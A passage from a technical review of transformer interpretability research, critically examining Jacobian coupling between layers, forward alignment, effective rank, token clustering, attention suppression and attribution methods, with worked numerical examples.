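In a single layer of the France prompt, the 45 Jacobians between different positions form 990 pairs. Of these, 120 share a source, 120 share a target, and 750 share neither. The paper's definition covers only the first two groups, but the diagram on Aubry and colleagues' poster shows a pair from the third, comparing the effect of position 1 on position 2 with that of position 3 on position 4. An average over all three groups would mix different kinds of comparison, and comparing two layers adds more combinations.

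Attention also makes these Jacobians vary more than a fixed set of weights would suggest. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, write out the attention part for the case where the attention weights stay constant:

H(s→t) = a_1(s→t) W_1 + a_2(s→t) W_2 + …

Here a_h(s→t) is the weight that head h at the target gives to the source, and W_h is the head's value matrix followed by its output matrix. The matrices W_h are the same for every pair of positions, but their proportions differ. (The full Jacobian also includes the effect of a change at the source on the attention weights, which Chowdhury calls the score pathway.)

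Suppose one head at the final "is" gives a weight of 0.8 to "France" and 0.1 to the second "capital", while a second head does the reverse. The Jacobian from "France" is then 0.8 W_1 + 0.1 W_2, and the one from "capital" is 0.1 W_1 + 0.8 W_2. If the two heads read and write in different directions, these Jacobians have quite different singular vectors. If the first head instead gave much more weight than the second to both words, the singular vectors would be almost the same. Pairs of positions that the same heads attend to should therefore tend to be more strongly coupled within a layer.

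Maiorca and colleagues provide some evidence that heads differ in this way. If the heads' contributions to a Jacobian were at right angles, as matrices, the size of their sum would follow from Pythagoras's theorem. The actual size was within 5 per cent of that value throughout the training of Pythia-410M, and at most 17 per cent below it in four fully trained models. This makes variation between token pairs unsurprising, but nobody has shown that it explains the variation between the particular pairs plotted by Aubry and colleagues. Those plots also compare different layers, whose heads have different weights.

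The coupling score also ignores the strength of a connection. If the same head gives "France" a weight of 0.8 and "the" a weight of 0.01, the attention parts of their Jacobians can have identical singular vectors, and the pair can score 1, even though a small change at "France" would have 80 times the effect of the same change at "the". Averaging over all sources would count both connections equally, although the one from "France" may matter much more to the prediction.

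Reporting the size of each Jacobian alongside its coupling would help. We can estimate that size with less computation by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from the source. Maiorca and colleagues summed these products over all heads and target positions in Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared the totals with the sizes of Jacobians through the whole model. The rank correlation averaged 0.635 across 85 documents. This is high enough to identify many of the influential positions in a text, but the estimate for any single connection, such as the one from "France" to the final "is", could still be quite wrong.

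## Whether aligned Jacobians mean that layers work together

Depth-wise coupling grows during training, and models with more of it do better on benchmarks. Aubry and colleagues interpret coupling as coordination between layers, but coupled layers could instead be redundant. Two layers can also share their leading directions even if neither responds to what the other adds.

### The link with benchmark scores

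For each model, Aubry and colleagues averaged the coupling over all pairs of layers, using questions from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They compared this average with the model's leaderboard score. The R² was 0.8, so coupling accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Parameter count, number of layers and width of the hidden state correlated less strongly with the scores.

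These averages include only depth-wise coupling at the last position of each prompt, so they don't show whether self-coupling or context-coupling predicts performance. In the France prompt, the measurement would cover the final "is" but not "France".

The reported p-value is about one in a billion, which an R² of 0.8 would give for roughly 25 unrelated models. But many of the models are related. They include three sizes of Llama 2, three of CodeLlama (which Meta built from Llama 2), and several each of Pythia and GPT-2. Models from one family share an architecture, often share training data, and have similar coupling profiles. If the models counted as only eight independent points, one per organisation, the same R² would give a p-value of about 0.003. Chance would still be unlikely to explain the link, but differences between families could explain much of it.

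The models differ in how much text they were trained on. Pythia 6.9B was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and scored 39.3, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion and scored 62.4. More training might increase both coupling and performance without either causing the other. Aubry and colleagues plot training tokens against scores, but they don't report whether coupling still predicts the score among models trained on similar amounts of text.

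The coupling score may also be higher for wide models, because unrelated Jacobians score higher when K is larger, and K was a tenth of the hidden state's width in this comparison. If all singular values were equal, unrelated Jacobians would score 0.89 in a model with 768 dimensions, like the smallest GPT-2, and 0.97 in one with 8,192, like Llama 2 70B. Wider models also tend to do better on benchmarks, so some of the correlation could arise without any difference in alignment. Real singular values are unequal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

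The correlation was even stronger (R² = 0.93) in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of tokens. Aubry and colleagues trained three of them to sort small photographs into ten classes, and measured coupling and test accuracy every 50 passes through the training data. However, the 33 points come from only three training runs, and both quantities rise during a run, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The result doesn't show whether the more coupled of two fully trained models would be more accurate. A better test would be to reward coupling during training, keep everything else fixed, and see whether accuracy improved.

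Aubry and colleagues also suggest that coupling explains why engineers can often remove, merge or reorder layers with little damage, since coupled layers are partly redundant. If so, high coupling would mean that layers duplicate work more than they divide it. Comparing the damage from removing strongly coupled layers with the damage from removing weakly coupled ones would test this idea, but Aubry and colleagues report no such experiment.

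### From shared directions to exponential growth

Aubry and colleagues also derive what coupling would do to a state's path. They start by treating the update at the last position as the block Jacobian times the present state:

x^l = x^(l−1) + J^l x^(l−1) = (I + J^l) x^(l−1)

The SVD writes J^l as U_l S_l V_l^T, with the writing directions in U_l, the singular values in S_l and the reading directions in V_l. If coupling is perfect, all layers share the same U and the same V. The derivation then assumes that U equals V and that the singular values are the same in every layer. Every Jacobian is now the same matrix, U S U^T, and applying I + U S U^T to the first state l times gives

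x^l = Σ_j (1 + s_j)^l (u_j · x^0) u_j

The part of the state along each direction u_j grows by a factor of 1 + s_j per layer. Suppose a state starts with equal parts along two directions whose singular values are 0.2 and 0.05. After 32 layers, the first part has grown by a factor of 342 and the second by a factor of 4.8. The state turns towards the first direction as it grows, so its path bends.

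The assumption that U equals V makes a large difference. Suppose every layer has one important reading direction v, one important writing direction u and a singular value s, and let ρ be the cosine between u and v. For each unit that the state starts with along v, L layers add

((1 + sρ)^L − 1) / ρ

along u, or Ls if ρ is zero. The coupling score is 1 whatever the value of ρ, but with s = 0.2 and 32 layers the results are very different.

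| Cosine between reading and writing directions | Amount added along u | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | Grows slightly faster than in equal steps |
| 0 | 6.4 | Grows in equal steps |
| −1 | 1.0 | Loses nearly all of its part along v |

The derivation's first step is also doubtful. Most language models use layer normalisation, so doubling the length of the state at position 10 would not change what attention receives or the update it produces. The derivative of that update along the state is therefore zero. The same is nearly true of the MLP's update, provided the state is much longer than what attention has just added. In such models J^l x^(l−1) is close to zero, even if the real update is large. The matrices I + J^l describe how a small change to the state grows, not how the state itself grows.

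*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), a version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch for whole models. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, multiplying the input embeddings by the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. Golden then froze the rescaling factors, attention weights and gates at their values for the prompt and computed a "detached" Jacobian. Multiplying the embeddings by this Jacobian reproduced the output with an error of about one part in a million, but only for that exact input.

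The function x · sigmoid(x), which many MLPs use, illustrates the difference. At x = 2 its value is 1.76. The ordinary derivative there is 1.09, and multiplying it by x gives 2.18, which is too high. With the sigmoid frozen, the derivative is 0.88, and the same multiplication gives the correct 1.76. But if x rises to 2.1, the function rises by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts, while the frozen one predicts 0.088. The growth derivation needs a matrix that reproduces the update, as the frozen derivative does here, whereas coupling compares matrices that predict the response to a change, as the ordinary derivative does.

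### Testing the assumptions on exact Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They also used an untrained copy of OLMo to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture alone.

The overlap between a layer's own reading and writing directions tests whether U equals V. It is an average squared cosine over the 64 leading directions of each kind, and it stayed below about 0.20 without the skip connection, so U and V differ for most of these directions. A value of 0.20 would still allow about 12 of the 64 to coincide, and those few might matter a great deal. The measure also ignores signs, so it can't distinguish the first row of the table from the last.

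The eigenvalues support the same conclusion. The matrix U S U^T is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are all real. In the measured Jacobians, about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations combined with stretching or shrinking. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. The figure is not enough to support that conclusion, because about 99 per cent of the eigenvalues of a random matrix of the same size would be complex.

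Forward alignment measures the overlap between one layer's writing directions and the next layer's reading directions. It would be high if layers built on one another mainly through their leading directions. In Llama it averaged 0.016, equal to chance, and removing the skip connection raised it only to 0.019. In OLMo without the skip connection, it rose from chance before training to 0.060 after, and reached 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. Training therefore created some matching between neighbouring layers in OLMo but almost none in Llama, which is of similar size.

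Farid compared how much single layers can stretch a small change with how much the whole stack can. The measure, called coherence, is

κ = ln σ(whole stack) / (ln σ_1 + … + ln σ_L)

where each σ is the largest singular value of a Jacobian that includes the skip connection. If two layers can each triple a change and together multiply it by nine, κ is 1. If together they only triple it, κ is 0.5. Pythia-70M had a κ of 0.67 before training and 0.36 after it, and for Pythia-160M the figures were 0.52 and 0.22. Individual layers came to stretch changes much more, but the directions that consecutive layers stretch most became less aligned. In the trained Pythia-70M, the six layers together stretched a change up to about a thousand times. With perfect alignment, it would have been more than a hundred million.

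These numbers suggest why a well-functioning model might avoid such alignment. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, prove that if every layer can stretch a change by at least M, and the cosine between each layer's main writing direction and the next layer's main reading direction is at least a, then the whole stack can stretch a change by at least

(aM)^L / a

With M = 3, a = 0.5 and 32 layers, this is about 860,000. Training uses derivatives taken back through the same layers, so they can explode too. In a small, five-million-parameter model, Ren and colleagues saw alignment between neighbouring layers increase before training collapsed. Low forward alignment may therefore help keep training stable, and it need not mean that layers fail to work together.

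### How coupling can coexist with these results

Layers share their leading directions, but one layer's output directions don't match the next layer's input directions. These findings are consistent because coupling compares output directions with output directions and input directions with input directions, while forward alignment compares one layer's output directions with the next layer's input directions.

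In the table above, any two layers in the row with a cosine of zero are perfectly coupled, because every layer reads along v and writes along u. But u is at right angles to v, so forward alignment is zero: the layers work in parallel on the same part of the state, and none reads what the previous one wrote.

Coherence can fall simply because each layer becomes more sensitive. In the same example with six layers, raising the singular value s from 0.2 to 2 lowers the coherence κ from 0.95 to 0.47 by Farid's formula, although coupling remains perfect throughout.

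If neighbouring layers are perfectly coupled, sharing both U and V, forward alignment must equal the overlap between a layer's own reading and writing directions. In Llama, forward alignment without the skip connection averages 0.019. The limit of 0.20 allows for layers whose own overlap is well above that average, and any such layer can't share both sets of 64 directions with the next layer. Coupling in real models must then be partial or limited to fewer directions.

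The three studies also measured different things.

| Study | Positions | Skip connection | What the study averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry and colleagues, benchmark comparison | Last position, with the rest of the prompt present | Excluded | Coupling scores, after comparing Jacobians within each prompt |
| Fernando and Guitchounts, overlap and forward alignment | Last position, with its state taken out of the prompt | Included, then removed | Jacobians over 1,000 texts, before comparing layers |
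| Farid, coherence | All 16 positions of a short text together | Included | Amounts of stretching, over eight prompts |

Averaging Jacobians across texts before measuring their alignment can change the result. Suppose a layer stretches two directions by 3 and 1 on one text, and by 1 and 3 on another. The average Jacobian stretches both by 2 and has no leading direction, although each text has a clear one. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* generalises this example and shows that averaging mainly keeps responses that are both large and similar across contexts. In four open models, the singular values and vectors of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of individual ones. So even if an average shows low forward alignment, one layer may still write exactly what the next is most sensitive to on the France prompt.

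To settle this, someone would have to measure both coupling and forward alignment on the same Jacobians for each prompt. Aubry and colleagues define a matrix that compares one Jacobian's reading directions with another's writing directions, but they report no results for it.

### Few directions survive all the layers

Leading directions are only part of what a layer does. Multiplying the Jacobians of all layers together, skip connections included, gives the effect of a small change at the bottom on the state at the top. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise this product by its effective rank,

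exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = s_i² / (s_1² + s_2² + …)

which is 10 if ten directions have equal singular values and all others have zero. For the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone, the effective rank was about 436. For all 32 layers together it was 6.7, although the state has 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 after. The calculation kept at most 512 singular values, so the true figure for the untrained model could be much higher.

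Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end" is about relative strength. If one direction had a singular value of 10 and the other 4,095 had 0.1, the effective rank would be about 20, yet a change along any of the 4,095 would still reach the top layer at a tenth of its original size. The measure also concerns small changes to a single state, so it doesn't limit how many facts about a prompt the model can use.

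We should expect some narrowing when we multiply many matrices. If the last matrix stretches one direction 100 times as much as any other, the output will mostly lie along that direction, whatever the earlier matrices did. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) proves a version of this for long products of random matrices, whose leading singular vectors align because of depth alone. Alignment within a product is therefore weak evidence that training has coordinated the layers. The comparison with untrained OLMo is better evidence, because the untrained model has the same architecture and depth as the trained one.

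To test what the narrowing depends on, Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's average Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder through which some directions feed into others. Removing the remainder raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45. They then kept both parts but expressed each layer's Jacobian in a random set of directions, which destroyed any match between layers. In OLMo, this raised the effective rank from 55 (in this version of the calculation) to 305, so the narrowing depended on how the layers' directions relate to one another. In Llama, the effective rank rose only to 16.5, so most of the narrowing did not depend on a match between layers.

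The OLMo result is probably better evidence than a high coupling score that layers work together, because it concerns what happens when one layer acts on another's output. But it still comes from averaged Jacobians, computed on states taken out of their prompts.

### How far a Jacobian reaches

A Jacobian is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and replacing "France" with "Peru" is a larger change. Researchers run into the same problem when they use derivatives to save computation. In activation patching, they replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run and measure the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates this effect by multiplying the change in the internal state by a derivative.

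The estimate can be almost unrelated to the actual effect. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.006. Replacing the ordinary derivatives with modified rules for passing relevance back through the network raised it to 0.956.

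The ordinary estimate works well elsewhere. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats GPT-2 as a low-error case on this task and Pythia-410M as a high-error one, because the replacements in Pythia go beyond the range in which a linear estimate holds. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small didn't make the estimates any more accurate, so other nonlinear parts of the model must cause much of the error.

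Because a block Jacobian covers only one layer, while these estimates cover all the remaining layers, it may stay accurate for somewhat larger changes. Nobody has measured how large a change the Jacobians in the coupling studies can describe accurately.

Even a perfectly accurate Jacobian does not show what a layer computes on a given prompt. If a layer's update were simply W x, its Jacobian would be W on every prompt, so prompts about France and Peru would give the same Jacobian but different updates. A real layer's Jacobian varies with the prompt, but it still measures only how the update would change if the state were slightly different. Even strong coupling between layers 9 and 16 at the final "is" therefore does not show whether either layer's computation involves Paris.

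## Separating a layer's work at one position from what it brings from others

When a layer adds something at the final "is" of the France prompt, a Jacobian doesn't show how much of it came from other positions. Researchers have tried to find out by switching off attention above a chosen layer and by dividing each new state into shares from different positions.

### The whole sequence as one state

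A process is self-contained if its present state determines its next one. The path at position 10 is not self-contained. In the France prompt and a copy that asks about Peru, position 10 starts from the same embedding of "is" and goes through the same layers, but the two paths separate once attention brings in information about the country.

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, therefore take the whole sequence as the state and treat depth as time:

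H^l = (x_1^l, …, x_10^l)

H^(l+1) = F^l(H^l)

F has an index because each layer has its own weights. In a model with 4,096 components per position, H^l contains 40,960 numbers for the France prompt. Because of the causal mask, the model can process any opening part of a prompt without the rest, but position 1 is the only single position whose path through the layers doesn't depend on other positions.

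### Positions as interacting particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet used the whole-sequence view to build a mathematical model of attention. They treat the states at different positions as particles on a sphere, which attract or repel one another as depth increases. At each moment, particle i moves in the direction of

Σ_j p_ij V x_j

keeping only the part at right angles to x_i, so that it stays on the sphere. Here p_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and V is the value matrix. If V is the identity matrix, each particle moves towards a weighted average of the particles it attends to. They gather in clusters, which can last a very long time before merging into one.

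With other value matrices, the outcome can depend on the attention weights as well. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, gives an example with two positions and two components, in which V multiplies the first component by 8 and the second by 3. A particle that attends only to itself turns towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0), because its first component grows faster. The first position does exactly this. Suppose it has settled at (1, 0), while the second is at (−0.8, 0.6) and gives weights of 1/3 to the first position and 2/3 to itself. Its update is then

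1/3 · (8, 0) + 2/3 · (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This is twice its present state, so the second particle doesn't turn at all. Yi proves that, for suitable query and key matrices, the particle also returns to this point after a small disturbance. In simulations from 20,000 random starting points, about 38 per cent of runs ended with the second particle away from both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The example disproves a 2024 conjecture that, with value matrices of this kind, almost all runs end with every particle at one of those two poles.

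It also shows what we would miss by following only the second position. Without the first position, the second would move from (−0.8, 0.6) to (−1, 0). With the first position present, the second doesn't move, so a depth-wise plot would show no change even though attention supplies a third of the weight at every step.

### Whether trained models cluster

These models usually leave out the MLPs, use the same weights at every depth and describe what happens after unlimited time. Real transformers have a fixed number of layers, and training can work against clustering. If all ten states of the France prompt became identical by the top layer, the model would have to make the same prediction at every position. The states of a model that predicts well therefore can't all be identical at the last layer, but they could still come close together in the middle layers.

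*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes tests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B that imitated unlimited depth by repeatedly feeding the top layer's states back into the first layer. The tests measured one minus the average cosine similarity between each position's state and the first position's. The paper reports that the results support the predicted collapse, and that experiments with random weights suggest the collapse is "a structural property of the architecture".

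The looping limits what we can conclude about normal use. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a second pass takes it beyond the depth it was trained for. The model might keep the states at different positions distinct through all 48 layers and lose the differences only afterwards. Cosine similarity can also make states look more alike than they are. If every state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and its own vector of length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between any two states is 0.9.

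Fedorov (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, proves that in a certain limit of very many layers, the randomness of untrained value matrices prevents collapse to a single cluster. Two positions can instead settle at opposite points of the sphere.

In theory, training can also make the states at different positions diverge late in the network. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a simplified model in which only the MLPs are trained. Under its assumptions, the states cluster early, stay close to the cluster through most layers and can leave it near the top, where the MLPs move them to reduce the loss. The loss in this model depends on all the final states jointly, not on a separate prediction at each position. Isobe and colleagues simulated 64 particles in two dimensions and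 note that these simulations are not measurements on pretrained transformers.

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, studied something closer to a real model. They trained 24-layer transformers on Wikipedia text, constraining the weight matrices to satisfy the conditions of their theory. With layer normalisation and the MLPs removed, the states shrank towards zero under one condition and grew without limit under another. Shrinking was associated with worse performance. In the growing case, the states formed groups whose members moved in similar directions, and similar groups appeared in the deeper layers of the full model. Partial clustering therefore seems compatible with useful predictions, although the evidence for the groups comes from two-dimensional projections, which can make separate groups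 look closer than they are.

### Switching off attention above a chosen layer

Nishikawa and colleagues tested the contribution of attention more directly, using Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers and 1,024 components per state. In this model, attention and the MLP in a layer both start from the same state, so the update is a simple sum:

H^(l+1) = H^l + A^l(H^l) + M^l(H^l)

One experiment deleted the attention term A from layer k up to the top, for every k from 0 to 23 (layers are numbered from 0). One version deleted it at all positions, and the other only at context positions, meaning all except the last. The later MLPs then work on altered states, so the result includes the indirect effects of the missing attention as well as the direct ones. A separate experiment deleted the MLP term M instead.

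The two versions of attention suppression give the same result at every position before the last, because the causal mask prevents the last position from affecting earlier ones. The published results for context-only suppression come from two of these earlier positions, "recognition" and "symbolic" in the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". They therefore don't show how the prediction after "methods" would change if only the context stopped updating.

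The study measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next-token prediction at both positions. Without any intervention, it was 2.07 at "recognition" and 4.66 at "symbolic". The table shows the absolute change in entropy when attention was removed from layer k and all layers above it.

| First layer without attention (k) | Change at "recognition" | Change at "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 | 1.01 |
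| 2 | 5.13 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| 18 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 23 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The effect at "recognition" with k = 1 is very large. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the model's uncertainty rose from that of an even choice among 8 tokens to that of an even choice among about 19,000. Keeping attention in layer 2 as well as in layers 0 and 1 reduced the change from 5.13 to 0.85, so layer 2's attention seems particularly important at this position.

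For both tokens, suppressing attention generally had less effect when it started near the top, but the effect did not decline steadily. At "symbolic", removing attention from layer 10 up changed the entropy five times as much as removing it from layer 2 up, even though the second intervention includes the first. Two distributions can have similar entropies while favouring quite different tokens, so a small change in entropy doesn't guarantee that the prediction stayed the same. The study's other measure, the gap between the two highest scores, has the same weakness. With all attention removed, the gap changed by only 0.008 at "symbolic", while the entropy rose by 3.84.

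### The critical depth of a token

To say when a position no longer needs attention, Nishikawa and colleagues define a token-wise critical depth. Let D(t, k) be the difference between the normal prediction at position t and the prediction with attention suppressed from layer k up. The critical depth is the lowest k for which

D(t, k′) ≤ ε for every k′ ≥ k

where ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. As in the stricter definition of settling depth by Yauw and colleagues, coming close only briefly doesn't count.

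They did not calculate this depth, because they set no tolerance and did not measure the full difference between the distributions. Their entropy figures allow a rough calculation, using the change in entropy in place of D. With a tolerance of 1.0, the critical depth is 10 for "recognition" and 17 for "symbolic". With 0.5 it is 18 for both, and with 0.2 it is 22 for "recognition" and 20 for "symbolic". With 0.1, neither position has a critical depth. The order of the two tokens depends on the tolerance, so the data don't establish which settles first.

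Critical depth differs from the settling depth measured with a lens. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), tokens settled late in most of its six models. In the dense models (those without a mixture of experts), the layers above the average settling depth held only 7 to 24 per cent of the parameters. A token could settle late and still have a low critical depth if its MLPs kept changing the prediction after attention had stopped contributing anything important.

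Suppression at all positions is a good test of whether the last position's column has become self-contained, because changes elsewhere can't reach that position once it receives nothing from attention. Nishikawa and colleagues tried this on "It would be a good idea to use this technique when" and recorded the rank of the intact model's most likely token.

| First suppressed layer (k) | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs |
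|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 |

They conclude that the choice of the next token depends more directly on the MLPs than on attention. This clearly holds when suppression starts at the lowest layers. When it starts at layer 12 or 16, however, removing attention lowered the token's rank more than removing the MLPs did. Removing the MLPs still had a larger effect on entropy in both cases, changing it by 5.03 from layer 12 up, compared with 0.56 for attention. In this prompt, late MLPs seem to matter more for how confident the model is, while attention above the middle still affects which token ranks first.

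The study presents figures for only two prompts and one small model. A prompt ending in "when" may need little context, which would explain why a single layer of attention was enough to bring the preferred token to rank 7. In the France prompt, however, the model would have to find the country. Deleting a term can also produce states that the remaining layers never received in training. Replacing attention's output with its average would be less disruptive, but Nishikawa and colleagues leave that test to future work.

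### Dividing a new state among positions

Layer-wise Integrated Gradients divides a new state into contributions from the states below it without deleting anything. It builds on integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. For example, if f(x) = x² and the baseline is 0, the derivative at x = 2 is 4. Multiplying that by the change in x gives 8, although f has risen by only 4. The average derivative between 0 and 2 is 2, and multiplying that by the change in x gives the correct total of 4.

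Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply this to one layer at a time in *LIG*. They move the states at all positions from a baseline to their actual values and measure how far the new state at position j moves as a result. Position i's contribution is its own change multiplied by the average derivative, summed over its components. Dividing by the total distance gives shares that add up to 1. We can then separate position j's own share from those of all other positions.

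Suzuki and colleagues observed the change with depth in a single sentence about a firm's falling income, which they ran through BERT-base, a 12-layer model. Near the input, each new state drew mostly on its own position and its neighbours. Around layer 4, states in "The firm's drop in net" drew more on distant but related words, such as "a decline of 19%". In layers 9 to 11, contributions were spread more evenly across the sentence. They give no average shares by layer, and say that the shift still needs to be quantified.

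This is the opposite of a simple pattern in which mixing comes first and local work later. But BERT has no causal mask and learns to fill in missing words, so information has to move in both directions and the answer doesn't have to end up at a single last position. An even spread in the upper layers could also arise because the states already have much in common, so each contributes a similar part and adds little new information.

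A position's share in its own new state reflects the skip connection as well as any local computation. A layer that left every state unchanged would still give each position a share of 1. The share also depends on the baseline, which is zero at every position in the plots for the example sentence. Suzuki and colleagues also tried setting the baseline at every position to the target position's state. The target position then doesn't change along the path, so its contribution is zero by construction, and they had to estimate it another way.

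### Importance by position, and change between neighbours

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, instead measure how much the final prediction depends on each position's state at a given layer. They use layer conductance, which also adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline. At each point on the path, it multiplies a hidden state's effect on the next-token score by how quickly that state is changing. The sum for each position is the part of the score's change that passes through that position at that layer.

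A ten-word window moved across eight texts so that every word appeared once at each of the ten positions, which kept differences between words from looking like differences between positions. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the last two words accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the importance in early layers, compared with 20 per cent for an even spread. Their share rose with depth until almost all the importance was on the last word.

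The end point follows from the architecture, since the model uses only the last position's top state to predict the next token. The rise in the layers below is more informative. Like the erasing experiments by Csordás and colleagues, it suggests by which layer the model has taken the information it uses from earlier positions. Content words, such as nouns and verbs, kept more of their importance at the start of the window than function words did.

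The profiles hardly differed between texts, with correlations above 0.99, even when Rahimi and colleagues scrambled the words. They take this as evidence that the profiles describe the model and not the text. It also means that we can't use an average profile to tell when information about France leaves position 6 in a particular prompt.

*Visualising Information Flow in Large Language Models via Diffusion Tensor Imaging* (Fabian, 2026) adapts a technique that maps the movement of water in the brain. It averages the components of each hidden state into one number and rescales the numbers within each layer to run from 0 to 1. It then compares how much these numbers change between neighbouring positions with how much they change between neighbouring layers. A result of 50 per cent means that the two changes are about equally strong. The paper calls what it measures "information flow", but this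 is not a transfer of information in the sense used here.

In a 24-layer GPT-2, the share of change between positions was 12 per cent in the first layer, fell to about 2 per cent, peaked at 55 per cent in layer 13 and ended below 2 per cent. The peak does not show that attention moves the most information in that layer, because Fabian's measure uses the average of each state's components. Two neighbouring states can differ greatly and have the same average, as (1, −1) and (5, −5) do. GPT-2's layer normalisation also subtracts this average before attention, the MLPs and the final prediction, so adding the same number to every component of a state would change the measure without changing any later update or prediction.

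Fabian also removed layers with low scores and then retrained the smaller models to imitate the original. Loss on unseen text rose by 19.1 per cent with 12 layers left and by 18.7 per cent with only three. Removing layers is an intervention, but such similar results after retraining don't show that the measure identified the right layers to remove. Removing randomly chosen layers for comparison would help test that.

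| Measure | What the number means | Does it test cause and effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention suppression (Nishikawa and colleagues) | Change in a prediction when attention adds nothing from layer k up | Yes, for this particular deletion |
| Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (Suzuki and colleagues) | Share of a new state due to each position's previous state, relative to a baseline | No, it attributes a change using derivatives |
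| Layer conductance (Rahimi and colleagues) | Share of the next-token score that passes through each position at one layer | No, it attributes a change using derivatives |
| Diffusion-tensor measure (Fabian) | Share of change in the average component that lies between positions and not layers | No, it describes differences between states |

### Whether the more informative axis changes with depth

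Suppose that lower layers mainly gather context and upper layers mainly refine the prediction at each position, roughly as in the proposed stages of inference. A change at position 10 in the lower layers could then have come from any of the nine other positions, and comparing positions would help to find its source. In the upper layers, position 10 would take in little from other positions, so comparing its layers could explain most of the remaining changes there.

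Work on faster inference offers some support. *POP* (2026) reports that the deepest layers are largely redundant while a model processes the prompt but critical when it predicts the next token. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) describes a method that omits the prompt's keys and values in the upper layers. The grid partly explains this redundancy, because upper-layer states at earlier positions have few or no layers left in which to influence later positions. But the architecture doesn't determine how far down the redundancy extends, so this has to be measured for each model.

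*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* also provides an exception, since generated tokens still attend to one another in the upper layers. Removing that attention lowered the model's score on knowledge tests from 45.7 to 43.0, and overall performance fell more when fewer lower layers had access to the prompt. Upper layers may therefore need little from the prompt but still need information from the answer so far. Similarly, in the "technique when" prompt, the preferred token had not regained first place when attention was missing from layer 16 of 24 upward.

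Local refinement also depends on context that arrived earlier. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tested how well different parts of a state in GPT-2 Medium predict where an MLP's nonlinear computation is needed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the full state scored 0.609, the part contributed by context 0.605, and the token's embedding alone 0.567. All three scores are low, but they suggest that what an MLP does at "is" depends more on what attention has brought there than on the word itself. A depth-wise analysis that starts above the last important attention step can describe the MLP's computation, but it can't show where the input came from.

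Copying is a clearer exception to the idea that mixing happens early. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) isolates groups of layers in Qwen3-8B and finds that late attention layers can copy a name or other entity by themselves, but only if the tokens around the entity have attended to it. Those tokens usually don't store the entity, yet blocking their attention to it impairs later copying. A position-wise search for the entity's name would therefore miss positions that the copying depends on.

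## Errors that come from averaging over the other axis

Depth-wise studies usually average over thousands of positions in many texts, so an apparent difference between layers can come from the mix of tokens at those positions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, describe such an error in all five models they examined.

### A mathematics effect made of spaces

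Li and colleagues disturbed either the first third or the last third of a model's layers and measured the fall in accuracy, which they call damage. To disturb a layer, they moved its output at every position a fifth of the way towards the average output at that position. They did this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with solutions, and on Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. Their measure is a difference of differences:

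(early damage on maths − early damage on prose) − (late damage on maths − late damage on prose)

Suppose that disturbing the early layers lowers accuracy by 10 points on maths and 6 on prose, while disturbing the late layers lowers it by 7 points on maths and 5 on prose. The extra loss on maths is (10 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 2 points greater for the early layers, which seems to show that they specialise in maths.

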